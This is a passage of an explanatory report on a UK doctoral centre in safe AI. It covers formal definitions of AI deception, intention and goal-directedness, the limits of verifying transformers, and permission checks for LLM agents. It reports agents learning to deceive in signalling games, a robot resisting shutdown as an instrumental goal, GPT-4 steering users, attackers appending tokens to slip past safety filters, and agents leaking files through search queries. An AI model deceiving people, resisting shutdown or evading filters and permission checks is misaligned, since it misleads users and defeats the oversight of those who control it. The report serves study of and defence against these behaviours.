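| 2021 | Benedikt Brückner | Verifying neural networks |
| 2021 | Matt MacDermott | Safe reinforcement learning and AI alignment |
| 2023 | Gabriel Freedman | Combining argumentation with language models |
| 2023 | Atri Sharma | Verifying machine learning models |
| After 2023 | Katharine Sparks | Combining language models with reasoning over knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) |
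| After 2023 | Basak Kocaoglu | A logical framework for reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits loopholes in its objective |
| After 2023 | Nathalie Kirch | Interpretability and robustness of language models |

None of the 11 project summaries for the 2019 cohort mentions language models, but at least three of the 12 for later arrivals do. The share of symbolic work seems to have changed less. By a rough count, four summaries in each group involve logic, verification or structured knowledge. The summaries are only a few sentences long, and others might classify some differently, so the comparison can show only large changes.

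The largest change is in the systems students apply their methods to. Henriksen proved properties of image classifiers, whereas Freedman put a graph of arguments around a language model. Neither built a purely symbolic system. Several students were already working on neural networks in 2019, so the centre did not suddenly abandon symbolic AI when chatbots became popular.

Some students also changed direction during their PhDs. Shahin Honarvar began in 2021 with a general project on testing machine learning systems, and in 2025 he presented Turbulence, a method for testing language models that write code. Schoots started out interested in AI inspired by psychology and finished with a thesis called *Untangling Neural Networks*.

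Kirch's project is further from the founding idea. She works on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study the internal parts of a trained network to try to find out how it computes its outputs. This work also aims to make AI understandable, but researchers start with a network that nobody designed to be readable, and they have no explicit model to verify.

The centre's admission rules nominally kept its focus on symbolic AI. According to its *Apply Now* page for 2024, machine learning proposals were welcome but had to be "explicit and clear about their symbolic components". The same page advertised at least four projects on language models. One would have combined them with a knowledge graph, which clearly meets the rule. Another would have used mechanistic interpretability to improve their reasoning, and its symbolic component is much less obvious.

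Other projects have little to do with either symbolic AI or the internal workings of models. Muhammad Malik studied what fruit pickers think of agricultural robots, and Ina Kaleva, one of the most recent arrivals, is investigating the privacy and safety of teenagers who use chatbots. These projects fit the centre's commitment to training in the social effects of AI, but they widen its scope well beyond what formal methods can address.

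### The last cohort and the successor

The cohort that arrived in October 2023 was the last of the five that King's had announced. By then, Black had applied to UKRI's next funding round for a new centre called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). UKRI (2023) listed it among 32 outline proposals that it invited to the full application stage.

UKRI funded only 12 of the new centres, with £117 million in total, according to the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023). STaR-AI was almost certainly not one of them. King's College London now offers it as a "King's Prize Doctoral Programme" and mentions no UKRI grant.

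The University of York won funding for SAINTS, a doctoral centre in AI safety. It plans to train 60 researchers in keeping autonomous systems safe for as long as the systems are in use, including after further training has changed them. UKRI therefore continued to fund doctoral training in AI safety, but shifted the emphasis from symbolic methods to safety engineering.

After 2023, the King's centre took on "aligned" students, who join its training and social activities but get their funding elsewhere. For 2024 it advertised at least four such places, all registered at King's. A later *Apply Now* page listed only one, also at King's, on how users can audit AI systems that help write articles.

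The centre held a three-day workshop on AI safety in the communications sector in April 2026 and its annual showcase in June. Students who entered in October 2023 should finish their four years in autumn 2027, when UKRI's eight-year programme also ends. The centre is therefore finishing its work with existing students, and there is no sign of another cohort on the original terms.

Imperial's role is shrinking along with the centre. Imperial supervisors still have PhD students to supervise, and the centre held its 2025 summer school at Imperial, with over 60 participants. But King's describes STaR-AI as a programme of its own law school and its departments of Informatics and Digital Humanities, and does not mention Imperial.

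Prospective students could easily miss this, because SAIL's website still has an old announcement, *Safe & Trusted AI CDT*, that directs readers to PhD vacancies at the centre. Anyone who wants to work with Lomuscio or Toni would do better to ask them about other funding.

### Where the graduates went

The *Theses* page lists ten people who have passed their final examination, seven from the 2019 cohort and three from 2020. At least two more have graduated, Mackenzie Jorgensen and Avinash Kori. The centre published conversations with Jorgensen (2025) about her thesis on the social harms of AI and with Kori (2025) about his on computer vision. The 12 theses range from verification to social media algorithms. One, by Francis Rhys Ward, defines and measures deception by AI agents.

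Of the centre's graduates, Henriksen has the best-documented next job. He was the first to finish, and told the centre in a 2023 interview that he had joined Safe Intelligence, Lomuscio's company, full time to continue research on robustness. He learned a formal method, extended it and took it into industry, as the centre's founders intended. However, the company's known applications are in areas such as lending and aviation, not frontier models.

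Richard Willis, from the 2020 cohort, has a closer connection to government work on AI safety. In 2025 the centre announced that he would become a postdoctoral researcher on a project about cooperative behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, funds the project. The post is not a job at the institute, and this is a single case.

Several students had contact with policy work during their PhDs. Jorgensen spent six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. Anna Gausen co-wrote a report on the security risks of generative AI for a centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Israel Mason-Williams, an aligned student, won a fellowship that prepares people for careers in European policy. Temporary placements like these do not show where people eventually work.

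The centre's answer to applicants who ask about careers is even weaker evidence, because it dates from July 2021, before anyone had graduated from the centre. It lists universities, start-ups, large AI companies and banks, but these are the destinations of earlier students of the two universities who worked on similar topics.

Showing that the centre is a source of frontier-safety researchers would require tracing every graduate, including those who left the field, because news pages tend to feature the successes. It would also require recording each graduate's work as well as their employer, since a job at a large AI company might involve improving advertisements and one at a small university might involve testing frontier models for deception.

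The count would also have to cover enough graduates to give a useful estimate. If four of the first 12 worked on frontier safety, that would be a third, but the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. A count after the last cohort finishes would be more reliable.

Even a high share would not prove that the centre was responsible, since people who already care about AI safety are more likely to apply. A fairer test would compare its graduates with the same supervisors' other PhD students, or with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the centre's graduates went into frontier safety much more often than either group, that would suggest its training and cohorts were partly responsible.

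## Formal definitions of deception, intention and goals

Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott, two Imperial students at the doctoral centre, took their questions directly from concerns about advanced AI. An AI system might deceive people because doing so helps it reach a goal. To test for such deception or prevent it, researchers first have to define what it means for a program to believe something, intend something or have a goal.

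Ward, Francesco Belardinelli, Francesca Toni and Tom Everitt proposed a definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Everitt worked at Google DeepMind and the other three at Imperial. Ward describes his PhD as a study of AI agents' incentives to manipulate humans in the Future of Life Institute's *Francis Rhys Ward*. He has since worked at the UK AI Security Institute and now directs research at Arrow, a new AI safety non-profit, according to MATS's *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*. Imperial College London lists Belardinelli as MacDermott's supervisor.

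### Structural causal games

The definitions use structural causal games, which are graphs with three kinds of variables. Chance variables are circumstances that no player chooses, decision variables are the players' choices, and utility variables are their payoffs. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow from a variable to a decision means that the player sees that variable before choosing.

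The game specifies how each chance and utility variable depends on the variables that point to it, but not how the players make their decisions. A policy specifies what a player does for each thing the player might observe. Once every player has a policy, the game determines how likely each outcome is.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give an example with two players. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which, and either defends its position or retreats. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller's payoffs are:

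| Signaller | Choice | Not attacked | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | Retreat | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreat | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone. The signaller averages $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$. If it honestly retreated when weak, the target would attack and the signaller's average would fall to 2.8.

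### When a false signal is deception

The 2023 paper defines belief, intention and deception by how agents behave:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it observed that the statement is false.
- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some alternative policy would be at least as good for it.
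- A signaller deceives a target about a statement if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the signaller does not believe it.

A weak signaller that defends meets all the requirements for deception. The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it doesn't attack, just as if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it saw that the signaller was weak. The signaller defends in order to prevent the attack, because if the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would retreat and get a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

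In a variant of the game, the signaller is under orders to defend, gets a payoff of 1 for obeying and doesn't care about being attacked. A weak signaller still defends, and the target still draws the wrong conclusion. But a guarantee against attack would not make retreating any more attractive to the signaller, so it misleads the target by accident.

A signaller with a different policy can also mislead by accident. Suppose it defends when its instruments indicate strength and retreats when they indicate weakness. If faulty instruments indicate strength when it is weak, it defends and misleads the target. Under the behavioural test, it believes that it is strong, so this is an honest mistake.

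Belief in this sense can be false, unlike knowledge in epistemic logic.

### Finding and removing the incentive to deceive

Part of the definition can be checked from the graph alone. A signaller can intentionally cause the target's decision only if a path of arrows leads from the signaller's decision, through the target's decision, to the signaller's utility. Deception also requires that the target can't see whether the statement is true, since otherwise it could not hold a false belief about it. When the signaller is under orders, no arrow leads from the target's decision to the signaller's utility, so the signaller cannot deceive the target, whatever the probabilities are. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove deception, because in the original game the path exists even if the signaller chooses to be honest.

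A developer can use this criterion to train an agent that has no incentive to deceive. Path-specific objectives remove the signaller's influence on the target during training, for example by cutting the arrow between their decisions. The signaller then learns to retreat when weak, because retreating gives it the best payoff from its own choice.

But cutting the arrow also prevents honest influence. In a second game by Sahbane and colleagues, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to a target, which has to guess the number. The signaller usually gains from a correct guess, but in a tenth of cases it gains more from a particular wrong guess. With the arrow cut, the signaller learns nothing, because its payoff depends entirely on the target's guess.

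Sahbane and colleagues therefore tried a shield that checks whole policies during training. It starts with a known honest policy and replaces it with a better one only if the new policy passes a test for deception. In both games, an agent trained with the shield learned the best honest policy, while an agent trained without safeguards learned to deceive. The games were small enough for the program to test every possible setting, and the target's policy was fixed.

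*Honesty Is the Best Policy* also describes experiments with language models whose goal was to be evaluated as truthful. The paper reports that its results can help to reduce deception in both language models and reinforcement learning agents.

### Intention and instrumental goals

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) develops the definition of intention in more detail. Its authors were the same four people plus MacDermott, with the same affiliations, and the doctoral centre supported both students. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

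Formally, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ an alternative from a chosen reference set. Let $Y$ be some outcome variables and $W$ the circumstances in which they are held fixed at the values they take under $\pi$. The agent intends those outcomes if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\big]$$

and nothing in $Y$ or $W$ is superfluous. The left side is the agent's expected utility. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative with those outcomes guaranteed. In the signalling game, the bluffing policy is worth 2.9. The honest policy would be worth 3 if the target were sure not to attack a weak signaller, so the bluffer intends to prevent that attack. It doesn't intend to prevent an attack when it is strong, because the inequality holds without fixing anything in that case.

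Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's decision must be an actual cause of any outcome it intends, at least in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner lacks this property. For example, a video recommender might earn most when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, it would intend viewing only in that case, not when it actually gets someone to watch.

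The definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee may resist being switched off because it could not deliver the coffee once off. If it were guaranteed to stay on, it would not need to resist, so under the definition it intends to stay on, even though nobody gave it that goal. Researchers worry about advanced AI partly because many different final goals could lead to such instrumental goals.

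The definition excludes side effects that an agent foresees but has no interest in, although lawyers sometimes count these as indirect intent. Under this definition, a system that knowingly misled people as a by-product of some other aim would not be deceiving them. Developers would still want to prevent this, so they would need other safeguards besides a test for deception.

### Testing for intention from outside

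Nobody can read an agent's beliefs and utilities from a large neural network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition of intention. If an observer guarantees an outcome and the agent then changes its policy, the agent intended that outcome. The two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy however its environment changes, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

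They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its policy. An agent that had trained with coins in many places went for the coin instead, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. This only approximates the formal test, because placing a coin nearby does not guarantee that the agent will collect it.

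Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This suggests the first answer was meant to get him to seek help.

In another case, the instructions told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to make the user say "monkey". These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how reliably the test works.

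In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, or that the name made it put harmlessness before helpfulness. The added sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4, and any test that rewords a prompt can have this problem.

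### Objections to the definitions

Judging belief by behaviour misses beliefs that don't affect behaviour. The bluffing signaller has observed that it is weak, but by this test it doesn't believe that it is weak, because it defends either way. The definition of deception still covers this case because it requires only that the signaller not believe the false statement. The problem is greater for the target's beliefs, because if a chatbot convinces someone of a falsehood that affects none of the decisions in the graph, the definition doesn't count this as deception.

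A language model's behaviour is also hard to interpret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt a similar notion of deception and cite the 2023 paper. They agree that researchers should test how a model responds to altered scenarios, but point out that a new prompt may change what the model believes, or start it playing a role, instead of revealing what it believed before. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know its basic drives, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so several combinations of the two may explain the same answer.

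Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, also distinguish planned deception from conditioned responses. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Watching how it responds to a sceptical owner would help to tell the difference. A single change of prompt, as in the GPT-4 demonstrations, may not be enough to distinguish the two in a language model.

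The definitions also need a causal graph that matches the agent's view of the situation. Researchers can draw one for a game with two decisions, but nobody has one for everything a frontier model might take into account. Ward and colleagues, citing work by Richens and Everitt, reply that a system that adapts well to many changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model. They argue that this roughly applies to GPT-4, but accept that it is unclear how far language models work this way.

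The choice of reference policy can also determine whether an action counts as intentional. The bluff is intentional when compared with the honest policy, but not when compared only with always retreating, because retreating would average 2.1 even with a guarantee against attack, less than the bluffer's 2.9. Ward and colleagues say that the reference set should reflect the relevant choices available to the agent. For a chatbot, these might include an honest answer, a refusal or a vague reply, and the definition does not specify which to use.

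The behavioural version avoids this problem by checking only whether the policy changes, but it can attribute intentions to almost anything that adapts, perhaps even a thermostat. Ward and colleagues accept that it covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the model of a rational agent.

Other researchers define deception without intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the signaller's favour. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also avoids intention, because researchers have not settled whether the concept is useful for language models. Leaving intention out makes deception easier to measure, but a signaller whose faulty instruments always overstated its strength would probably count as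 deceptive.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects to such purely behavioural labels. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and hides the trade, although nothing in the program favours misleading anyone. Ward and colleagues' test would not attribute an intention to the program either, since it would flip its coins whatever outcome was guaranteed.

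Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods: denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, and admitting to one that never happened, which brings no benefit. If a model favours only the useful falsehood, this is evidence that it misleads for advantage. In his experiments on two families of open-weight models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without such a mechanism. In other cases, the model's preference for misleading the recipient depended on what the recipient knew. He also asks where a deceptive strategy came from, which the Imperial definitions don't consider. For example, GPT-4's aim of eliciting "banana" came from its instructions.

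*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition of intention to an algorithm's design. In this sense, an outcome is intentional if the algorithm was structured to cause it. Intention of this kind may be easier to establish, because designers can document their reasons, but it shows what the designers intended rather than what the trained system intends.

### Measuring goal-directedness

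A test for intention concerns one outcome at a time. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure of how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a given goal. The measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute goals to a system if this helps them predict what it will do. MacDermott and Belardinelli were at Imperial, James Fox at Oxford and the London Initiative for Safe AI, and Everitt at Google DeepMind. The doctoral centre also supported this work.

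Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on the left or right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80% of the time. Measuring how goal-directed the mouse is first requires predicting how a cheese-seeking mouse with that success rate would behave. Many policies reach 80%, such as always walking towards cheese on the right but only 60% of the time towards cheese on the left. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random policy with the required success rate, which avoids adding any other assumptions. In this example, the mouse would walk towards the cheese 80% of the time on either side.

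Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better such a policy predicts the behaviour than pure chance does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*}}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the actual policy and $U$ the utility function for the supposed goal. The maximum is over the most random policies $\pi^{*}$ for every attainable level of utility. The sum covers all decisions $D$, each with $|D|$ options, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before making the decision. For the mouse, with natural logarithms,

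$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 - \log 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that walks at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, since a longer run of choices can provide more evidence.

When the goal is unknown, the program searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on an agent that crosses a 4 × 10 grid beside a cliff. Both scores fell as the agent's behaviour became more random. When they enlarged the target area, the score for the true goal fell because success was easier and gave less evidence of a goal. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares,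 so a goal of reaching only those squares still predicted its behaviour well.

MEG doesn't require a causal graph if researchers can run different policies in the environment. But it may take too much computation for complex systems, and the score depends heavily on which variables they measure. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the actions it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in computing a language model's score for the text it writes. They treat a high score as evidence of a goal, but warn that a low score may only mean that researchers didn't measure the right variables.

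Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Some of their examples are weak objections to MEG. They worry that a mouse's random behaviour would look goal-directed if there were no cheese, or if every path led to the same result. MEG is zero in both cases whatever the mouse does, which seems right because its behaviour gives no evidence about whether it is pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such problems could be easily fixed.

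Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, and if the maze contains only one piece, all three goals predict the same behaviour. They add that MEG treats the environment as random, while real agents respond to one another, which quickly makes the calculation intractable. In their view, the measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers this an advantage, because the measure makes the candidate goals explicit. MacDermott and colleagues also started from the idea that goals are useful for prediction, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

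Later work tries to separate goals from ability, since an agent may fail because it is incompetent rather than because it lacks a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has, and finds that most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, are not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, small classifiers that look for information about the goal in the agent's internal activations. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that looking inside a network might reveal goals more reliably than behaviour does. A probe can find information about a goal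 inside the agent, but to show that the agent uses this information, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the agent's actions changed.

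## What formal verification can offer frontier models

To prove that a frontier model never deceives its users, researchers would need both a definition of deception that a computer can check and a verifier that can handle the model. The definitions in the previous section work for games with two decisions. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, but DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from 2024, has 671 billion, nearly 5,000 times as many. Frontier models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than most other networks of the same size.

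### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer processes text as tokens, and its attention layers let each token collect information from the others. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. The softmax function then turns a token's scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into weights:

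$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer's output is the average of the values, with these weights.

Both steps make verification harder. A ReLU network multiplies unknown activations by fixed weights, which is a linear operation, but the dot product multiplies two unknowns, because the query and the key both change with the input. Softmax then makes every attention weight depend on every score.

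Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, work on the products. Suppose $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1. Two linear upper bounds on $qk$ are $1 + q - k$ and $1 - q + k$. Each is exact along two edges of the square of possible inputs, but 4 too high at one corner. Taking the smaller of the two at each point would be tighter, but the result is no longer linear. Liu and colleagues notice that the smaller of two numbers equals the first minus a ReLU of their difference, so a verifier can reuse the known linear bounds for ReLUs. This gives a family of valid bounds:

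$$qk \le (1 - \alpha)(1 + q - k) + \alpha(1 - q + k), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The baseline, an earlier method, always uses $\alpha = 0$. The best version of the new method adjusts $\alpha$ for each product by gradient descent until it proves the property.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, tighten the other step. Suppose a layer averages three values, −9, 5 and 15, and the verifier has to show that the average is positive. Each $e^{s_j}$ may be anywhere from 1 to 2, so each weight on its own lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Bounding the weights separately gives

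$$-9 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.2 + 15 \times 0.2 = -0.5$$

which proves nothing. But these weights add up to only 0.9, so no scores can produce them. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that the true minimum always occurs when some number of the lowest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. The verifier sorts the values and tries each cut-off. Here the minimum comes from raising only the first score, which gives $(-18 + 5 + 15)/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5$ and proves the property. For $K$ tokens there are $K + 1$ cases to try, instead of $2^K$.

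They also prove that no method using only the range of each score can do better. A better method would also have to use how the scores vary together, since they all come from the same input.

### The transformers that researchers have verified

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested their method on image classifiers with a single attention block. The table gives the percentage of images certified with standard bounds and with theirs. The MNIST rows count only images that the network classified correctly. The others count all images, of which the networks classified 71% (Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing) and 35% (CIFAR-10) correctly:

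| Task | Largest change per pixel | Standard bounds | With exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The improvement is large in some rows, but the best method still certifies few images in the harder tasks. More tokens also make certification harder, and frontier models can take in hundreds of thousands of them. On synthetic attention problems, the share certified fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16, and to none with 32 or more.

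Liu and colleagues verified ten text classifiers that label film and business reviews as positive or negative. Eight had one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model. Each of the 1,400 tasks allowed changes to the vector that represents one word of a review. For six-layer models, the new method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did. This ratio compares the largest change each method could certify, so it is not a certified rate like those in the table.

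The average time per review on the film dataset rose from 6 seconds with one layer to 16 minutes with six. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the six-layer model has roughly nine million weights, excluding its word vectors. DeepSeek-V3 is about 70,000 times larger.

These classifiers also run once and output one label. A chatbot runs its network once for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the next input. A proof about a 500-token answer would have to cover 500 runs, with the same build-up of error that limits proofs about controllers. Nothing in either paper suggests that better bounds alone will close a gap this large.

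### Guarantees that don't open the model

Some methods get around the problem of scale by treating the model as a black box. Randomised smoothing runs it on many copies of an input with random noise added, and gives the majority answer. If the majority is large, a small change to the input cannot overturn it. For two possible answers and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer is safe against any change of length up to

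$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $p$ is the share of noisy copies that give the majority answer and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is less than half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

A chatbot gives text rather than one of two answers, so *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues) adds an oracle that sorts each response into classes, such as harmful and harmless. The certificate is that small changes to the input will not move the response from one class to the other. It depends on the oracle sorting responses correctly, and it is statistical because a sample gives only an estimate of $p$. It also applies to the majority vote, so a company that deploys the model without the vote doesn't get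 the guarantee. Existing guarantees covered one type of input at a time, but an attacker can alter the picture and the text together, as Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. Their method covers both at once.

A safety filter placed in front of the model can have its own guarantee. Erase-and-Check, a 2024 method by Kumar and colleagues, protects against attackers who append meaningless tokens to a harmful request to get it past the filter. To guard against up to 20 extra tokens, the program erases the last token, the last two and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on the full prompt and all 20 shortened versions. One of these must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the extra tokens cannot hide it. This proof holds for a model of any size, but it does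 not show that the filter will recognise the original request.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that methods at the scale of large language models certify such wrappers, give statistics about prompts, or monitor what the model does. None of them proves anything about the worst case of the model's own computation, though some do not aim to. King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) announces a £300,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to detect biased, deceptive or harmful behaviour in language models and quantify confidence in each detection. The project uses "verify" more loosely than Lomuscio does.

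### What the proof would have to state

A faster verifier would still need a specification. For text, the usual one is local robustness around a word's vector, or embedding. Suppose "good" is at (0.9, 0.4), "great" at (0.6, 0.9) and "bad" at (0.7, 0.2). (The numbers are invented, but words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors, because people use them in similar sentences.) If we measure distance by adding the differences in both coordinates, "great" is 0.8 from "good" and "bad" is only 0.4 from it. Any region around "good" large enough to contain "great" also contains "bad", and a classifier that treated all three alike would be useless. A smaller region might contain no word except "good", and the proof would then cover infinitely many vectors that no sentence can produce.

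Liu and colleagues accept that their own specification has this problem. They point to earlier work that draws a box around a chosen set of words. In the example, a box with corners at "good" and "great" leaves out "bad". But someone has to choose the words, and a box cannot describe a paraphrase that changes the length or order of a sentence. A developer could also prove robustness without a verifier by listing the permitted rewordings and testing every one, but ten words with five synonyms each already give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, versions of one sentence.

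Images pose a milder form of the same difficulty. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying models against changes in properties such as shape, size and style instead of changes to pixels. This is closer to what users care about, and resembles Lomuscio's plan to verify models against changes of background or viewing angle.

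Robustness is still a modest property. What people most want from a frontier model is that it causes no harm, which one might write as

$$\text{for all prompts } x \text{ and all possible answers } y: \quad \neg\,\mathrm{Harm}(x, y)$$

Every term in the formula has a precise meaning except $\mathrm{Harm}$. Whether an answer about drug doses does harm depends on who asked, what they do next and what else they know. Answers that are harmless individually may be dangerous in combination. If a developer replaces $\mathrm{Harm}$ with a classifier's output, the formula becomes precise, but a proof would show only that the model never produces text the classifier flags as harmful. The model could still produce harmful text that the classifier misses.

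An agent's actions are easier to specify than a model's answers. "The agent never deletes a file outside this folder" and "the agent never sends money without approval" have clear meanings because a computer records files and payments. Ordinary software also handles these actions, so proving that the agent follows such rules need not involve the model.

### Proofs about the software around the model

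An agent based on a language model acts through tools, such as a mail program or a web browser. A permission system can check each action the model proposes before the tool carries it out. Suppose an office assistant may read confidential files and send email outside the company, but may not do both without approval. A model checker needs only two facts about the state: whether the assistant has read a confidential file, $r$, and whether a person has given approval, $a$. The specification is

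$$AG\big(\mathit{send} \rightarrow (\neg r \vee a)\big)$$

There are four states, and the permission system has to block sending in the one where $r$ is true and $a$ is false. The checker covers any action the language model could propose in any state, so the result holds for a model of any size, including one that an attacker has taken over with instructions hidden in a document. Shielding has the same advantage for a small neural agent.

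The proof also shows how easily a specification can miss something. Once someone has approved one email, $a$ stays true and the assistant can send ten more without asking again. If it can search the web, it can also put the contents of a confidential file in a search query, which does not count as sending email. The checker would report the specification as true in both cases. A designer would have to require a separate approval for each message and list every way information can leave the company.

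Real agents have more routes than this. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that wider access to tools and outside data exposes agents to attacks well beyond a single user's prompt. It adds that decisions about memory, tool permissions and delegation between agents can contain these weaknesses or make them worse. These are design decisions in ordinary software, so formal methods can apply to them.

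Proofs about ordinary software can scale to useful systems. In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. That took years of expert work, and the software around an agent changes far more often than a kernel does. It takes less work to check rules while the agent runs, as the monitoring tool AgentSpec does. Such checks can make an agent safer but less useful, for example when an assistant has to wait for approval before every email. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification, verification and enforcement, cites work on both proofs and runtime checks, along with research on how much the checks reduce an agent's success at its tasks.

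### The Safe AI Lab's work on assistants and large models

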